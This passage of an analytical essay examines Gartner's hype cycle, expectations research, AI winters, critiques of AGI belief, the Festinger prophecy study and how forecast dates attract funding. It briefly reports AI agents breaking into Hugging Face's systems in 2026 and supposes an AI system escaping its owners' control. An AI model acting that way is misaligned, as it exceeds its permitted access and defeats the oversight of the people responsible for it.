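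The collapse comes from the delay between the discovery of a flaw and the experts' reaction to it. But in this model, reports turn sceptical purely with age, however good the technology is, and never turn enthusiastic again. Hashemi and colleagues deliberately left out technical maturity. Their model could therefore explain why people suddenly abandon a technology, but not why they would come back to it.

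### How many technologies follow it?

Steinert and Leifer (2010) carried out the first careful test in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*. They reviewed Gartner's charts for the energy and utility sector from 2003 to 2009, which contained 46 technologies, and examined three in more depth: tidal power, solar cells and power stations that turn coal into gas before burning it. For each, they counted news articles to measure visibility and internet searches to measure interest, then compared the results with Gartner's method. They strongly criticised the method and recommended that Gartner adopt an explicit mathematical model so that analysts could calculate where a technology belonged.

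Three technologies are too few to give a success rate, and article counts measure attention, which can also rise because of a scandal. Dedehayir and Steinert later reviewed the evidence in *The hype cycle model* (2016) and again found problems with Gartner's reports. However, Steinert co-wrote both papers, so the review isn't fully independent.

Michael Mullany, a technology investor, wrote a broader retrospective covering Gartner's annual charts of emerging technologies after he searched for one and found none. Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) includes his comments on the first chart, from 1995. Object-oriented programming had since become so common that nobody remarked on it, while "emergent computing" had vanished. Speech recognition had looked nearly ready in 1995 but took decades longer to mature.

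Mullany's firm, Icon Ventures, said Gartner's predictions had held up "Not that well." *Worth Reading* (2020) lists among his conclusions that many technologies simply die, that others improve while nobody is watching, and that observers missed major technologies even as they became mainstream. Mullany had to judge for himself which technologies counted as major, and hindsight makes that easier.

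In *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024), The Economist estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies went from excitement through disappointment to widespread use. Of those that fell into the trough of disappointment, about six in ten never recovered. If both figures describe the same technologies, about half fell into a trough, since the fifth that recovered were four in ten of those that fell. Another three in ten fell and never recovered, and the remaining half never had a slump. These shares depend on how The Economist defined a trough, but they suggest that most breakthrough technologies don't go through the full cycle.

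Gartner's charts can't show whether the hype cycle explains which expectations survive, because its analysts place technologies on a curve they have already drawn. Even a technology that never disappoints anyone has to be placed somewhere on that curve. The analysts also select the technologies for each year's chart from about 2,000 that Gartner profiles, so the charts aren't a random sample of inventions.

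### Promises that recruit money and people

In the hype cycle, inflated expectations are a mistake that people eventually correct. A group of sociologists has studied the effects expectations have while people still hold them. *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), by Borup, Brown, Konrad and van Lente, is the standard statement of this approach. Hashemi and colleagues quote its definition of expectations as "real time representations of future technological situations and capabilities".

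In this view, expectations are performative, meaning they help change what happens. Suppose a company announces that it will sell a new kind of engine within five years. Investors put in money because they expect sales. Universities start courses because they expect jobs, and students enroll. Rival companies start their own projects to avoid falling behind, and officials write safety rules before the engines are on sale. Each decision makes the engine more likely to arrive and the original promise more credible to the next person.

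If excitement pays for engineers, the height and speed of the maturity curve depend on the excitement curve, so the two can't be neatly separated. An early collapse in excitement could kill a technology that would have worked, and long enthusiasm could rescue one that started badly. How often either happens is hard to measure, because investors also put more money into technologies that already have better prospects.

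Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) note in *Disappointment or hype?* that several scholars in this tradition dismiss Gartner's curve as a folk theory. Those scholars' studies of other technologies found repeated hypes, small disappointments within larger booms, and optimistic and pessimistic stories circulating at the same time. This pattern probably describes most technologies more accurately than the curve does, but it is much harder to turn into a forecast.

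### Specific and general expectations

Specific expectations are about one product or method, such as a particular company's home heating unit, while general expectations are about the future of a whole field, such as clean energy. When a product fails, people can give up on it but still believe in the field. This may explain how belief in a technology survives the kind of collapse that Gartner's curve describes.

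Ruef and Markard (2010) examined such a collapse in *What happens after a hype?*, a study of stationary fuel cells, which produce electricity and heat in a building by combining hydrogen with oxygen. Around 2000, manufacturers hoped to sell them within a few years as replacements for household boilers. Ruef and Markard tracked these expectations through press coverage and compared them with what companies and public bodies did.

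Attention to fuel cells peaked in the early 2000s and then dropped as manufacturers postponed their products. Specific expectations weakened more than the general belief that fuel cells would have a place in a cleaner energy system, and companies and funders continued much of the work. Vicsek and colleagues report that Ruef and Markard called such a period "disillusionment", in which expectations are no longer extravagant but are still more positive than negative.

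The study supports the idea that general expectations can outlast specific ones, but it covers only one technology and can't show whether the surviving expectations were justified. In Japan, companies began selling home fuel cells in 2009 and have since installed hundreds of thousands with the help of subsidies, but the government had hoped for 1.4 million by 2020. They remain rare in most other countries. The people who kept their general belief were partly right, but the launch dates predicted around 2000 were badly wrong.

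A more serious problem is that "specific" and "general" are relative. Belief in fuel cells is general compared with belief in one manufacturer's boiler, but specific compared with belief in clean energy. When an expectation fails, an observer can usually find a broader one that survived and call it the general expectation. The distinction therefore explains something only if the observer decides in advance which expectations count as specific and which as general. Broad beliefs are also easier to keep because fewer events could refute them. If a boiler promised for 2003 isn't on sale that year, the prediction has failed, but hardly anything could prove that fuel cells have no future.

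### What survived the expert systems boom

In the AI boom of the 1980s, companies expected expert systems to take over specialists' decisions, one narrow field at a time. Some also hoped programmers could reach broader intelligence by adding more rules. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen trace the AI winter that followed to the difficulty of acquiring knowledge from people and representing it in a program. Specialists often couldn't explain how they made decisions, so programmers had little to write down.

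The systems were also expensive to maintain. The one that configured orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation grew to several thousand rules, and staff had to change about half of them each year as the company's products changed. Some companies sold computers designed to run Lisp, then the main programming language of AI. Their sales began to collapse in 1987, when ordinary workstations could run the same programs for less money.

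Buyers therefore had good reasons to leave, but most of those reasons applied to this method, and they didn't show that intelligent machines were impossible. Moravec's dates in *Mind Children*, published in 1988 as the boom was ending, rested on computing power instead. Other researchers kept working on neural networks, programs that learn from examples through layers of simple connected units. Most of the field had neglected these since 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critique of the simplest kind.

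The broader aim of human-level AI survived because people attached it to new methods: first early programs for logic and games, then expert systems, and from the 2010s neural networks. Gartner's curve follows one technology, so it can't show these shifts. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen suggest that the history of AI is better understood as many overlapping hype cycles, one for each technique.

It is less clear how many people kept the aim. Nobody surveyed researchers about human-level AI in those years, and some researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence" because it had become embarrassing. Once the field recovers, a belief that only a dedicated minority held through a bad decade can look like one that the whole field held.

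Specific expectations can also survive the collapse of their markets. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to enter everyday knowledge into a computer by hand so that programs could reason with common sense. He and his colleagues were still adding to it decades after most of the field had given up on the approach. They were able to continue after the wider market collapsed because they had found funders who were willing to wait.

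The history of software agents shows that a lasting general belief in a technology may be little help in predicting when it will arrive. In 1996 the computer scientist Hyacinth Nwana warned that businesses that didn't invest in agents might be "committing commercial hara-kiri", as Pitkäranta and Hyvönen recall. Three years later, he and a colleague wrote that their assumptions had been too optimistic. In December 2024 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, predicted that agents would take over much of the logic in business software. Working agents have since arrived, but they run on language models that didn't exist in 1996, so someone who invested in agents that year could have lost the money despite being right about the idea.

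Charts of AI's summers and winters often hide these differences. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen combined 16 illustrations of AI's history, rescaling each to run from −10 at its coldest point to +10 at its hottest. The illustrations generally showed 1995 to 2010 as a winter. None mentioned agents or the Semantic Web, a plan to label information on the web so that programs could reason about it, although both attracted much research in that period. The combined chart shows how people remember AI's history, which may differ from how confident researchers felt at the time. The rescaling also gives every illustration's peak the same height, so a modest boom in one can look as large as an enormous boom in another.

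### Disappointment in the newspapers

Vicsek and colleagues measured expectations in a year when some observers thought another AI winter might be starting. They analysed 208 articles about AI published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Three graduate students coded each article for 40 variables, including whether it emphasised benefits or costs. They also recorded hype rhetoric, meaning extremely positive or grandiose expectations, and disappointment rhetoric, meaning statements that AI had fallen short of earlier hopes.

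Most articles contained neither hype nor disappointment, but disappointment was the more common of the two. One *New York Times* article, for example, described how IBM had scaled back its grand plans for Watson, which had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. But benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. AI working well was mentioned in 57% of the articles, and AI's shortcomings in 53%. A few articles mentioned both, such as by praising one system and criticising another. Vicsek and colleagues concluded that the newspapers showed moderate disillusionment, in Ruef and Markard's sense.

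The articles were more hopeful about AI's future than about its present. About 41% compared the two, and the great majority of these expected AI to improve in at least some respects. This looks like the fuel-cell pattern, in which people lose faith in current products but not in the field. But the newspapers mostly expected better tools. "Artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" rarely appeared, and often when they did, someone was criticising them. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that the press sustained belief in human-level AI during the lull.

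Benefits dominated in 71% of articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, compared with 12% of articles that quoted nobody with a stake. University researchers who described their own systems also counted as having a stake. Some of the gap may come from the choice of subject rather than the choice of sources, since an article about a product launch will usually quote the people launching it.

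The students coded only one year, so the study can't show that disappointment had grown. But Vicsek and colleagues had article counts from 2010 to 2024. Coverage was low until about 2015, peaked in 2019, declined, and then rose sharply in 2023 after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The second rise went far above the first, whereas Gartner's curve has a single peak followed by a gentle recovery.

Researchers' predicted dates barely changed between the AI Impacts surveys of 2016 and 2022, even though the earlier rise and fall in press attention happened between them. Two surveys can't rule out a temporary swing around 2019. Still, a slump in press coverage doesn't show that experts moved their dates later.

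The language changed after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, five months after the last articles in the sample. Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, studied the websites of six chatbots, the public statements of 17 prominent technology figures, and *New York Times* articles up to August 2024. Talk of superintelligence, marginal in the earlier articles, was now prominent. In February 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a successful transition to a world with superintelligence perhaps the most important project in human history. Bareis argues that such promoters need journalists and users to spread their claims, and that somebody profits even when the hype fades.

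Bareis chose this material to reconstruct a hype, so it doesn't show how common such language was. He also defines hype as an exaggerated and implausible promise. By that definition, calling a promise hype assumes that it is unrealistic, but an observer in 2023 couldn't know which promises about chatbots would fail. Some scholars use "deep hype" for very large promises that last for decades, which are even harder to judge before their outcomes are known.

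### What the curve leaves out

Gartner's curve has no dates on its time axis. According to SmartData Collective, Gartner's analysts estimate how long each technology will take to reach the plateau of productivity, from less than two years to more than ten. They can't read these estimates off the curve, so they have to judge how hard the remaining problems are, as any other forecaster would. For AI, the usual three to five years would have been far too short, since neural networks fell out of favour around 1970 and became the leading method only in the 2010s.

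The curve also doesn't show which technologies will recover. Gartner's analysts can label a technology "obsolete before plateau", but that judgement too comes from outside the model. If The Economist's estimate is about right, most technologies in a trough stay there, so a slump is no reason for confidence, even though a believer can always call it the trough that comes before success. Somebody who kept faith in AI after 1988 needed another argument, such as Moravec's calculation, and keeping a predicted date required an estimate of how long the remaining work would take.

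## How does the story of AI's arrival keep belief alive?

Few people who expect human-level AI have worked through a calculation like Moravec's. Many have instead picked up a story in which each advance in AI is a step toward human-level machines. This story has a beginning and an ending but no fixed length, so people can keep believing it after a predicted date has passed. Critics have compared the belief to a conspiracy theory, a religion and a wish for rescue.

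### From Turing to the ending

The story usually begins with Alan Turing, the British mathematician who proposed in 1950 to test machines by whether they could pass for people in written conversation. He expected that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Then comes the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, whose organisers conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. In a report that year, Marvin Minsky called human beings "instances of certain kinds of very complicated machines". Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, see this remark as an early version of today's talk about AGI. If people are machines, engineers should eventually be able to build one that does what people do. The pioneers had predicted this outcome before anyone had made much progress toward it.

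The usual steps in the story include Deep Blue's chess victory in 1997, the victory of DeepMind's AlphaGo over the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and the release of ChatGPT in 2022. A historian could describe these events without assuming that they lead to AGI, treating Deep Blue as a very good chess machine and ChatGPT as a tool for writing and looking things up. People who expect the story to end in AGI take each event as evidence about machines that don't exist yet. Hanna and Bender object that when people treat a program that predicts words as an early form of AGI, they credit it with the ability to do quite different work, such as filling gaps in social services or solving climate change.

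People who tell the story of AI also choose its steps in hindsight. In 1985 an enthusiast would have counted expert systems as a step toward human-level AI, but many later accounts treat them as a detour. If people keep only the advances that led to later progress, the path will always look direct.

Believers sometimes add a step to the story of AI's arrival before anyone has checked it. In late 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he believed he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, while working with the company's chatbot, Claude. Nobody had verified the proof when Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving." Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* interprets Wang's post as an implicit reaction to Alpöge's claim. If the proof fails, the hypothesis will still be open, but believers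 may conclude that the next model will prove it.

But Wang had other reasons. He expected upcoming models to automate AI research and then improve themselves. He also urged the industry to stop assuming that superintelligence is inevitable, so he thought people could still change the outcome.

### How a setback becomes a delay

A believer can respond to bad news and still never doubt that human-level AI will arrive this century. Suppose a believer and a doubter each assign probabilities to it arriving within ten years, later this century, or not this century. The believer assigns 0% to "not this century", and the doubter assigns it 20%.

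Then AI programs stop improving for several years. Suppose both people think such a setback had a 10% chance of happening if human-level AI was less than ten years away, a 50% chance if it was coming later in the century, and an 80% chance if it wasn't coming this century. To update, each of them multiplies each original probability by the matching chance of a setback, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The table also shows a second, equally informative setback. (For simplicity, the ten years don't run down in the meantime.)

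| | Within ten years | Later this century | Not this century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believer at the start | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Believer after one setback | 17% | 83% | 0% |
| Believer after two setbacks | 4% | 96% | 0% |
| Doubter at the start | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Doubter after one setback | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Doubter after two setbacks | 2% | 43% | 55% |

After a setback, a believer and someone less certain both postpone the date they expect AI to arrive, and both do the arithmetic correctly. But the believer started with zero probability that AI would never arrive, and no setback can raise it, so the believer can only treat each one as a delay. Supporters of the von Braun paradigm treated cancelled space projects in much the same way.

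The doubter also finds "later this century" more likely after the first setback than before it, so expecting a delay is not a mistake in itself. The believer's mistake was to rule out from the start the possibility that human-level AI might not come. Hardly anyone would give that possibility a probability of zero if asked, but somebody who never considers it is in practice doing so.

The story also has a hopeful and a frightening version, which makes it even harder to contradict. A believer can count a scientific discovery by an AI system as a step toward abundance, and an AI system escaping its owners' control as a step toward catastrophe. If believers treat both as evidence that the predicted AI is coming, and slow progress as only a delay, very little could count against the prediction.

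### Promises that stay out of reach of refutation

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) offers a theory of why this belief lasts. Ordinary hype makes people feel that an opportunity is about to close, and it fades when the product disappoints. "Deep hype" consists of promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time in the future, which makes them nearly impossible to check now.

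He finds nine kinds of uncertainty that protect the promise of AGI. Four concern the technology itself: what it is, what people would use it for, when it will come and what it would be worth. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. Each lets promoters adjust their claims. If an AI system does one job badly, they can point to another, because nobody specified which jobs AGI had to do. Insulin, by contrast, is a narrowly defined product. If it had failed to control diabetes, its promoters could hardly have found it a new purpose.

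The argument works well for the definition of AGI, which forecasters do change, but less well for the timing. Belsunces Gonçalves writes of an "ever-receding technological horizon", yet he quotes several forecasts with dates. In 2011 Shane Legg of DeepMind gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. In September 2024 Sam Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, which means between 2030 and 2032 if "a few" is two or three. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in June 2025 that AGI would begin to happen in 2030.

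In a 2023 interview, Legg still gave 2028 as his date for AGI, so his prediction had not slipped. The dates in surveys of AI researchers have moved closer since 2016. Recent dates for AGI have not kept receding the way official dates for Mars landings have.

The forecasts are still hard to prove wrong. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2024 that AGI could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer, which no outcome could contradict. Legg's forecast is more precise, but if 2028 passes without AGI, he can legitimately reply that he gave it only an even chance. Testing his probabilities would require scoring many of his forecasts and checking whether about half of the events he gave an even chance happened.

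Belsunces Gonçalves also claims more certainty than his theory allows. He argues that nobody can verify the promises of AGI yet, but when he explains why it counts as a fiction, he states flatly that it is not technically feasible. The same uncertainty prevents him from knowing that AGI won't come. He groups AGI with nuclear fusion, quantum computing and brain-computer interfaces as technologies that are always just beyond reach. But surgeons have already implanted brain-computer interfaces that let paralysed people move a cursor, so a technology can spend decades in this group and then leave it.

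### Conspiracy theories and religions

In the MIT Technology Review article *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, Heaven (2025) sees parallels between belief in AGI and the way conspiracy theorists think. He calls the machine that believers expect "a dream, unmoored from reality".

Every invention is only an idea until somebody builds it. The comparison with conspiracy theories is also poor in one respect, because conspiracy theorists usually explain a lack of evidence by claiming that powerful people have hidden it, whereas AI companies sell their systems to anyone who wants to try them.

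It fits better where believers rely on insiders. In *On the Miraculous Tradition in Silicon Valley Thought*, the political scientist Dave Karpf discusses Ezra Klein, a *New York Times* columnist who became convinced that AGI was close partly through sources in the field. Karpf admits that these people know things he doesn't, but adds that insiders tend to be believers already and have professional reasons for optimism. An outsider can do little to check evidence that stays inside a company, like the material that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

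Other critics compare belief in AGI to religion. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, likens it to eschatology, the part of a religion that deals with the end of the world, and says the sheer excitement makes him suspicious. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, the essayist Freddie deBoer lists several precedents, including a Xhosa girl in southern Africa who told her people that killing their cattle would bring rebirth and drive out the British. They believed her, and a famine followed. He also lists the Jacobins of the French Revolution, who expected a republic ruled by virtue and reason. He thinks such hopes are a constant of human life, and that every generation of believers thinks it is cleverer than the ones that were wrong.

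Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) gives a history that partly conflicts with this. It finds no popular predictions before modern times that technology would destroy civilisation. The nearest equivalent was the Christian millenarian movements, which expected Christ to bring a permanent utopia. Predictions of technological destruction were still absent when the Industrial Revolution began in the 1770s. Benjamin Franklin watched early balloon flights and saw that air power would one day transform war, but hardly anyone else had similar thoughts.

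So when technology really was about to transform human life, most people didn't notice. This is a problem for the idea that belief in AGI comes from a permanent human urge to see the present as a turning point. Palladium still describes a common pattern in modern fears, from nuclear war and overpopulation to AI, but acknowledges that each prediction has its own reasoning and must be assessed separately.

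### Turning points and miracles

deBoer rests his own explanation on two "pillars". People are deeply dissatisfied with modern life and have stopped believing that gradual improvement is possible. They also tend to assume that they live in the most important period in history, simply because it is the one they are in.

deBoer's best evidence comes from a thorough, well-sourced essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on choosing embryos for desirable traits. Near the end, Alexander wondered whether people would still be growing old and getting type 2 diabetes in 2070, but gave no argument for thinking they might not. The sudden drop in standards struck deBoer. A gap like this is a useful sign that a writer is relying on a story, although Alexander had given reasons elsewhere, notably in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario he helped write.

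deBoer compares AI with the Human Genome Project, which he remembers people expecting to make much of medicine unnecessary and perhaps even to end death. The results fell far short of that. Yet doctors now sequence genes routinely to choose cancer treatments and diagnose rare diseases, so the project is an example of an exaggerated promise about a technology that did arrive.

He also argues that "tomorrow will be more or less like today" is the best bet anyone can make. This is true for a single day, but it can be a bad bet over longer periods because small daily chances add up. If a world-changing event has a one in 10,000 chance of happening on any given day, the chance of getting through thirty years without one is only about one in three.

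Karpf is suspicious because AGI would be so convenient. Its promoters expect it to solve climate change, replace missing government staff and supply new sources of energy, all at about the time people need them. He summarises their attitude as "AGI must be coming soon, because it has to." He describes how they reason backwards from the assumption that AGI will exist within ten years. It will need far larger models, which will need more electricity than anyone can generate today, so they conclude that there will have to be a breakthrough in fusion power. Science-fiction writers build plausible worlds this way, but needing fusion power doesn't bring it any closer.

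At least one believer has argued almost exactly what he paraphrases, though his paraphrase might seem a caricature. In 1998 the science-fiction writer David Brin, commenting on Vinge's prediction of a technological singularity, placed it in a long tradition of hopes that knowledge would lift people to a higher state. The tradition included Marxism, eugenics, 1950s nuclear power, and the space colonies that enthusiasts planned in the 1970s and 1980s. Brin said he believed in the singularity anyway, because the alternative was too awful to accept. He thought weapons of mass destruction were spreading so fast that humanity would need to grow wiser quickly to survive.

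Brin saw the pattern clearly, but it didn't change his mind. His reason supports a hope that the singularity will come, but it isn't evidence that it will. But plenty of people who expect AGI soon are afraid that it will kill them, and convenience can't explain their belief. Karpf himself allows that the believers may be right this time.

### What happened when the flood didn't come

People who think that failed predictions make believers more committed usually cite *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. It describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed extraterrestrials had sent her messages that a great flood would strike North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group under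 false pretences to see what would happen when the flood didn't come.

By their account, the group had previously shunned publicity. Several times that night Martin told everyone to hurry outside to meet the saucers, but none came. Early in the morning she announced a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. Her followers then eagerly contacted newspapers and invited others to join them. Festinger explained this with his theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their actions, and try to reduce it. Someone who has given up a job for a prophecy may find it easier to reinterpret the failure than to admit the mistake, and winning converts makes the reinterpretation more comforting.

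The University of Michigan unsealed Festinger's papers early in 2025, according to the history website Bunk. Kelly (2025) studied them and concluded in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* that the book's central claims were false. The group had sought converts well before December. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's leading followers, had sent out press releases in August and September. Shortly before the flood was due, he lost his job at a university health centre after trying to convert student patients. After the prophecy failed, Martin took it back and the group broke up.

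The researchers also influenced the group they were studying. Riecken, whom its members called "Brother Henry", posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climactic events. Kelly reports that the team fabricated psychic messages. He also believes the researchers knew their conclusions were false, but this is harder to establish than the group's break-up.

Evidence from outside the archive also supports his case. Other researchers who watched groups with failed prophecies mostly found less enthusiasm afterwards, among them Hardyck and Braden with a Pentecostal group in 1962 and Balch and colleagues with a Baha'i group in 1983. Two studies of the Jehovah's Witnesses, who have predicted the end of the world several times, found that the failures damaged their efforts to win converts.

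But the Witnesses still exist, so a movement can survive a failed date even if it suffers. Scholars of religion such as Melton and Dawson have argued that many do. Kelly replies that they mostly studied groups that still existed, and that they miscounted some of those. Of five groups that Melton listed as survivors, Kelly finds two fell apart at once, one lost many members and one left too little evidence to tell. Melton and Dawson also both counted Martin's group as a survivor.

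A commenter in *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, an online discussion of Kelly's paper, argues that Festinger's team is, ironically, a better example of its own theory than Martin was. The team's prediction about the group failed, and they responded by promoting their theory harder than ever. But this works as an example only if they sincerely kept believing the theory. If they knew that the evidence was false, as Kelly thinks, they were deceiving their readers, and dissonance doesn't explain that.

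The record of AI looks more like Kelly's version than Festinger's. Most AI researchers responded to the disappointments of the 1970s by saying little about dates rather than promising more. Kelly notes that some of Martin's followers remained in UFO circles after leaving her. They gave up a specific expectation but kept a general one, as many believers in AI did when expert systems failed. This seems more ordinary than the process Festinger described, in which people become more certain after being wrong.

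### Does it matter where a belief came from?

People could believe in AGI because they are unhappy, want to live in important times or enjoy the story, and AGI could still be on its way. Similarly, a passenger may suspect engine trouble only because he is afraid of flying, and the engine may still be failing. Rejecting a belief merely because of its origin is known as the genetic fallacy.

The critics' explanations still matter for how much weight to give other people's opinions. If people would expect AGI whether or not it was coming, the number who expect it is not evidence that it is. The same applies to insiders' confidence if AI companies mainly attract people who already believe AGI is coming. Measurements of the technology itself can still be evidence.

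Believers such as Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, point to measurements. METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's capabilities index would show the same growth if nobody had ever heard of Turing or Dartmouth. To answer them, a critic has to find a fault in the measurements or in what people infer from them. The inference is weaker, because evidence that models complete longer tasks each year doesn't show that this will lead to a machine that does nearly everything people do. A believer who fills that gap with the arrival story is still relying on the story.

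Sceptics have a story too, in which every boom is a bubble. deBoer writes, for example, that science has bubbles as the economy does. In 2026 agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and several AI researchers warned of human extinction. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* presents all this as "another cycle of hype and mania" and notes how well such fears suit the AI companies. It may be right about who benefits, but the break-in still happened. A sceptic who believes the bubble story can treat any setback as proof that the boom was empty and any success as more hype, and so can dismiss unwelcome evidence as easily as a believer can.

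Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the industry has used a long history of tales about intelligent machines to control the debate. It says the real answer to the researchers' warnings is to challenge their framing, not their numbers or probabilities. That isn't enough to answer a forecast, because the fact that people have long told stories about robots doesn't settle whether a one in ten chance of catastrophe within a decade is a reasonable estimate.

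### What would count against the ending

Someone who has a forecast and not just a story can name in advance an observation that would make human-level AI less likely to arrive at all, as well as likely to arrive later. That observation must be more probable if human-level AI isn't coming than if it is. A single failed product is poor evidence, since products fail in either case. Five years without progress on a broad range of unsaturated tests, while developers multiplied their computing power a hundredfold and tried several new methods, would be much better evidence.

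A sceptic also needs to say what result would prove them wrong. It could be an AI system that does the whole job of most office workers for a year, without people correcting it, at companies that have no stake in selling it. A sceptic who would call even that a bubble isn't making a forecast either.

Legg's date offers a test soon. Someone who shares his even chance of AGI by 2028 might give a 40% chance to a later arrival and 10% to AGI never arriving. If 2028 ends without AGI, that 10% should rise to 20%, because half of the original probability has been ruled out. Someone who had given "never" no chance would only have to choose a new date.

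## How do predicted dates and funding support each other?

A predicted arrival date can help raise money for the research that is supposed to meet it. If an AI company persuades investors that human-level AI is five years away, those investors have a reason to pay for computers and researchers now. The company uses the money to build a better system, which attracts customers and press coverage. It can then point to the improvement when it predicts its next date and asks for a larger sum.

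Investors care how near the date is because they could put their money elsewhere in the meantime. Someone who wants a 10% annual return would pay about $62 million today for $100 million in five years, but less than $6 million for the same sum in thirty years. At 15%, these values fall to about $50 million and $1.5 million. A higher required return therefore lowers the value of distant payoffs by a larger proportion, which gives anyone raising funds a motive to name an earlier date.

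Predicted dates and funding can support each other without deception, because money often does speed up research. But that support can weaken if a company runs out of results to show, a funder asks outsiders to check the promises, or interest rates rise.

### Promises in grant applications

AI researchers have shaped their language to suit funders since the field began. John McCarthy said in 1973 that he had invented the term "artificial intelligence" when he and his colleagues "were trying to get money for a summer study in 1956". The technology journalist Brian Merchant quotes the remark in a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. But an attractive name isn't a forecast, and most scientists try to make their proposals sound interesting.

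*Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023) offers more direct evidence from interviews with 25 AI specialists in Britain. Many admitted they often had to make slightly exaggerated promises to secure funds. They also worried that hype would lead people to expect or fear more than specialists could deliver. Some tailored their proposals to the government's current strategy, while others kept the older aim of advancing AI as a science.

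People rarely admit to exaggerating unless they have done it, so the interviews are good evidence that funding affects what researchers promise. They are weaker evidence about arrival dates, because an inflated claim about a three-year project is very different from a forecast of human-level AI. Galanos also found that funders mostly wanted industrial or military uses, not artificial brains. Their money gradually drew the field away from its original aim.

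### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM showed journalists a computer that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English, with a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, suggested that machines might translate important kinds of text within three to five years. American agencies wanted to read Soviet science and spent about $20 million on machine translation over the next decade.

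In 1964 the agencies asked for a review, and the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce, the Bell Labs engineer who had asked Marvin Minsky how long he would have to wait. The committee had readers rate human and machine translations of the same Russian passages for clarity and loss of information. It also compared costs and counted the available translators.

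ALPAC reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and about twice as expensive as human translation. The United States had no shortage of translators, and the committee saw no immediate prospect of useful machine translation of general scientific text. Most American research on the subject then stopped for about a decade. A textbook that Muehlhauser quotes exaggerates slightly in saying that the government cancelled all its funding for translation projects. A few projects continued, and in 1970 the Air Force began using a program called Systran to translate Russian documents.

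Some experts had changed their forecasts well before the money stopped. By 1960 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, one of the field's first full-time researchers, was arguing that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible. His example was "The box was in the pen." A reader knows the pen must be a child's playpen, because a box doesn't fit inside a writing pen, but a program would need a great deal of general knowledge to work this out. Dostert's deadline had also passed by then, but the agencies kept paying for several more years, until somebody measured the results.

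### The Lighthill report

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council, which funded much of the country's academic AI research, asked the mathematician James Lighthill for an outside opinion of the field. He read the literature, corresponded with researchers and compared their results with their earlier hopes, but unlike ALPAC he ran no tests. In his 1973 report, he saw some value in automating specific tasks and in using computers to study the brain. He was much more critical of robots and general-purpose programs, which were supposed to connect those two areas.

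His main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". A program that has ten options at each step faces 100 possible sequences after two steps and 10 billion after ten. A method that works on a toy problem can therefore fail on one that looks only a little harder.

Optimistic dates damaged the researchers' case. Scientists had written to Lighthill that an all-purpose intelligence might be possible in the 1980s and that machines might surpass people by 2000. He cited these letters as a reason to distrust the field. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the British government then ended support for AI research in all but two universities.

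Most researchers did not share the optimism of Lighthill's correspondents. In Donald Michie's 1972 poll, taken before the report appeared, only about a quarter expected human-level AI within twenty years. The funding cuts can't have caused that caution, but they may help explain why so few researchers volunteered dates afterwards.

In the United States, the military research agency DARPA also reduced its AI funding around 1973, after Congress told it to focus on research with a military purpose. How far total funding fell is disputed. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson, whom Muehlhauser cites, thinks the promise of useful applications kept funding up, and he calls roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". Danny Hillis, later a computer designer, remembered finding explosive growth at MIT's AI laboratory in 1974. When he returned a few years later, the problems there looked much harder.

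Galanos also objects to the usual idea of an "AI winter", because AI is made up of many applications and some kept developing when trust and funding were low. These accounts are compatible if the money moved from general intelligence to practical programs. Someone who looks only at a steady total budget can miss the loss of funding for the goal that people had made predictions about.

### The Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing

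In 1981 Japan announced a ten-year plan for "fifth generation" computers that would reason, understand speech and translate between languages. Work began in 1982, and the government spent roughly $400 million. The engineers aimed for machines that could make 100 million to a billion logical inferences a second.

Japan's deadline gave rival countries a reason to spend money long before Japan had built anything. American companies formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation. Britain started the Alvey Programme, with about £350 million, ten years after the Lighthill report. DARPA launched its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over a decade.

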